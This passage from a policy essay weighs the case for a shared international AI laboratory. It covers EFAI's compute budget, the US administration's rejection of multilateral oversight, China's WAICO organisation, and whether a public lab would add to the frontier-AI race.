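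Britain's AI Security Institute has partly solved that problem without building a frontier model, because Anthropic and others let it test their models before release. A shared laboratory could ask for the same access, and might get it more easily if its members made early testing a condition of selling AI in their countries.

New methods suit a small laboratory better still. At 40% of an H100's rough top speed, EFAI's yearly hours would provide

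10⁸ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about seven times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, so EFAI could spend a year training one model that would already be out of date. It would do much better to run 140 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, or 1,400 at a tenth of that size. If one experiment produced a much more efficient training method, computing power would matter less.

A method that works well in a small model may offer no advantage in a large one, and the laboratory could test this only on a cluster many times the size of its own. After a first success, it would have to borrow a gigafactory or hand the method to a company. EFAI should probably negotiate access to a gigafactory now, before the gigafactories promise all their chips to customers.

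This kind of laboratory would be worth having, and its members would probably stay because it costs them so little. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, a small price for a chance at a breakthrough. But governments shouldn't describe it as a way to share frontier AI, because a hospital in Lyon or Warsaw would still buy its best model from an American company when EFAI opened, and probably for years afterwards.

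### What the United States would gain and lose

The United States could put a shared project at the frontier by joining it, but currently shows no interest. In September 2026, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN to ask for international oversight of AI, President Trump called such oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The United States also stayed out of that month's call by Germany, Canada and other countries for a new oversight body. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the call resembled a proposal by Anthropic, so at least some American companies are closer to the German and Canadian governments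 on oversight than to their own.

The Trump administration seems comfortable with promises from American companies and with limited deals between two governments, but it objects to bodies in which many countries have a say. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of these commitments gives another government a vote or a right to use a model. The United States has also made a narrow agreement with China about AI incidents, according to the Center on International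 Cooperation.

A joint project would offer the United States some advantages. Its allies could contribute money, engineers and the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Allies might also be more willing to restrict their exports if they shared in the results. A common security standard would make it harder for China to steal a model through the least careful ally.

The drawbacks are easier to see from the US government's perspective. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it would supply most of the hardware but receive a minority of the benefits. It would also have to share control over who may use the models. For example, allies with real votes could have objected to the June order against Anthropic before it took effect. American companies would have to give up secrets they now profit from.

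An American government that joined would therefore want a majority or close to one, as in Forethought's draft treaty. The allies might accept that, but they would then depend on the country whose decisions they were trying to protect themselves from. A project founded without the United States could set terms in advance for it to join later. Administrations change, and the ITER episode suggests that Congress can withdraw support for a project and later restore it.

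### China and its own organisation

China's public position is more welcoming. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. China would give up less than the United States by agreeing to this, because limits on the most capable models would restrain the United States first, as the current leader. China also has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. Its government may be sincerely worried about safety too, and a rule that suits China's interests could still be a good one.

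China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through an agreement that it and 28 other countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, lists WAICO's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but doesn't mention a shared laboratory, chips or access to models.

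WAICO is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, may have joined mainly because they were invited, since none of the American-led or European projects proposed either as a founding member.

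The capacity-building offer that came with it is modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If the other 28 founders shared them all equally, each would get about 36 a year, and the offer is open to more countries. But the places have a timetable and a government's backing, while the UN is still trying to raise $3 billion for its global fund. Officials who train in Shanghai will probably learn on Chinese models and may go on using them at home. That would be a fair return for China on a cheap programme, which the UN network and the European projects could easily match.

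Joining a shared frontier project would be a much bigger step for China. It could gain a legal supply of advanced chips and some assurance that the Americans weren't preparing a surprise. In return it would have to open its data centres to inspectors, share methods with countries that now accuse its companies of copying, and perhaps stop publishing its strongest models, which are free and bring it customers and goodwill worldwide. China has little reason to accept these conditions as long as WAICO gives it a leading role without them.

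Chatham House thinks it is arguably harder to start an international body now than just after the Second World War, because most leading AI companies come from two rival countries. The fusion project ITER has kept the United States, China and Russia as partners despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but a commercial fusion plant is decades away, so they give up little by sharing. A frontier model, by contrast, makes money and finds software flaws within weeks of its release.

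The rivalry has some advantages for smaller countries. WAICO members still seem free to join the UN network or buy American services. Indonesia, for example, could send engineers to Shanghai, apply to a UN centre for chips and pay for Claude. A shared project that demanded exclusivity would lose countries like this, so it would be wiser to ask only that members protect what the project gives them.

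### Another competitor in the race

People who worry about the speed of AI development have a different objection to a shared laboratory: if it succeeded, it could speed up development further. A new developer at the frontier would compete for the same chips and engineers, and its rivals would have another reason to release models before testing them properly. The laboratory would also be under pressure to rush, even though it was publicly owned, because governments that had spent €30 billion would want results before the next election.

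Reddel and Pataki believe their laboratory would avoid the companies' dangerous competition because it would serve society rather than shareholders. This is only partly convincing, because in the same article they describe the project as perhaps Europe's last chance to catch up and promise a share of a multi-trillion-euro market. A laboratory with those goals would be competing with the companies whatever its statutes said.

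A shared project could absorb existing developers instead of adding another. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With five developers, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A sixth raises it to 5.9%, while merging the five into two lowers it to 2.0%. The real numbers are unknown, and a merged developer with everyone's chips might build riskier models than any of the five would have. But it could also delay a model without being overtaken by rivals, which the five can't do.

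The plans differ a lot in how soon they would absorb or shut down rival projects. Brundage would start with the merger, which companies would carry out together in small steps. MAGIC would shut down its rivals by law. Belfield's partnership would first train a frontier model and bring in the private projects only later, so for several years it would be the extra competitor that critics fear. If the private projects never joined, the partnership would have made the race worse.

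Absorbing a company also takes money or legal force. OpenAI alone was worth about $500 billion in late 2025, more than ten times the cost of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. Only the American government could realistically make OpenAI or Anthropic join a shared project, and it doesn't want such a project. Companies share hardware when it benefits them, as when Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's data centre, but each still trains its own models.

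The middle powers have no frontier developer to absorb. Mistral comes closest, but EFAI has left it out, and Mistral plans to expand its own computing power. At 1% to 3% of the size of Colossus 2, EFAI is too small to make developers in California move faster, so the argument that it adds a competitor has little force yet. That argument would be much stronger against a European project that filled several gigafactories. Before paying for such a project, governments could require any large European developer that wants public chips, including Mistral, to work inside it, so that the money produces a bigger team instead of another rival.
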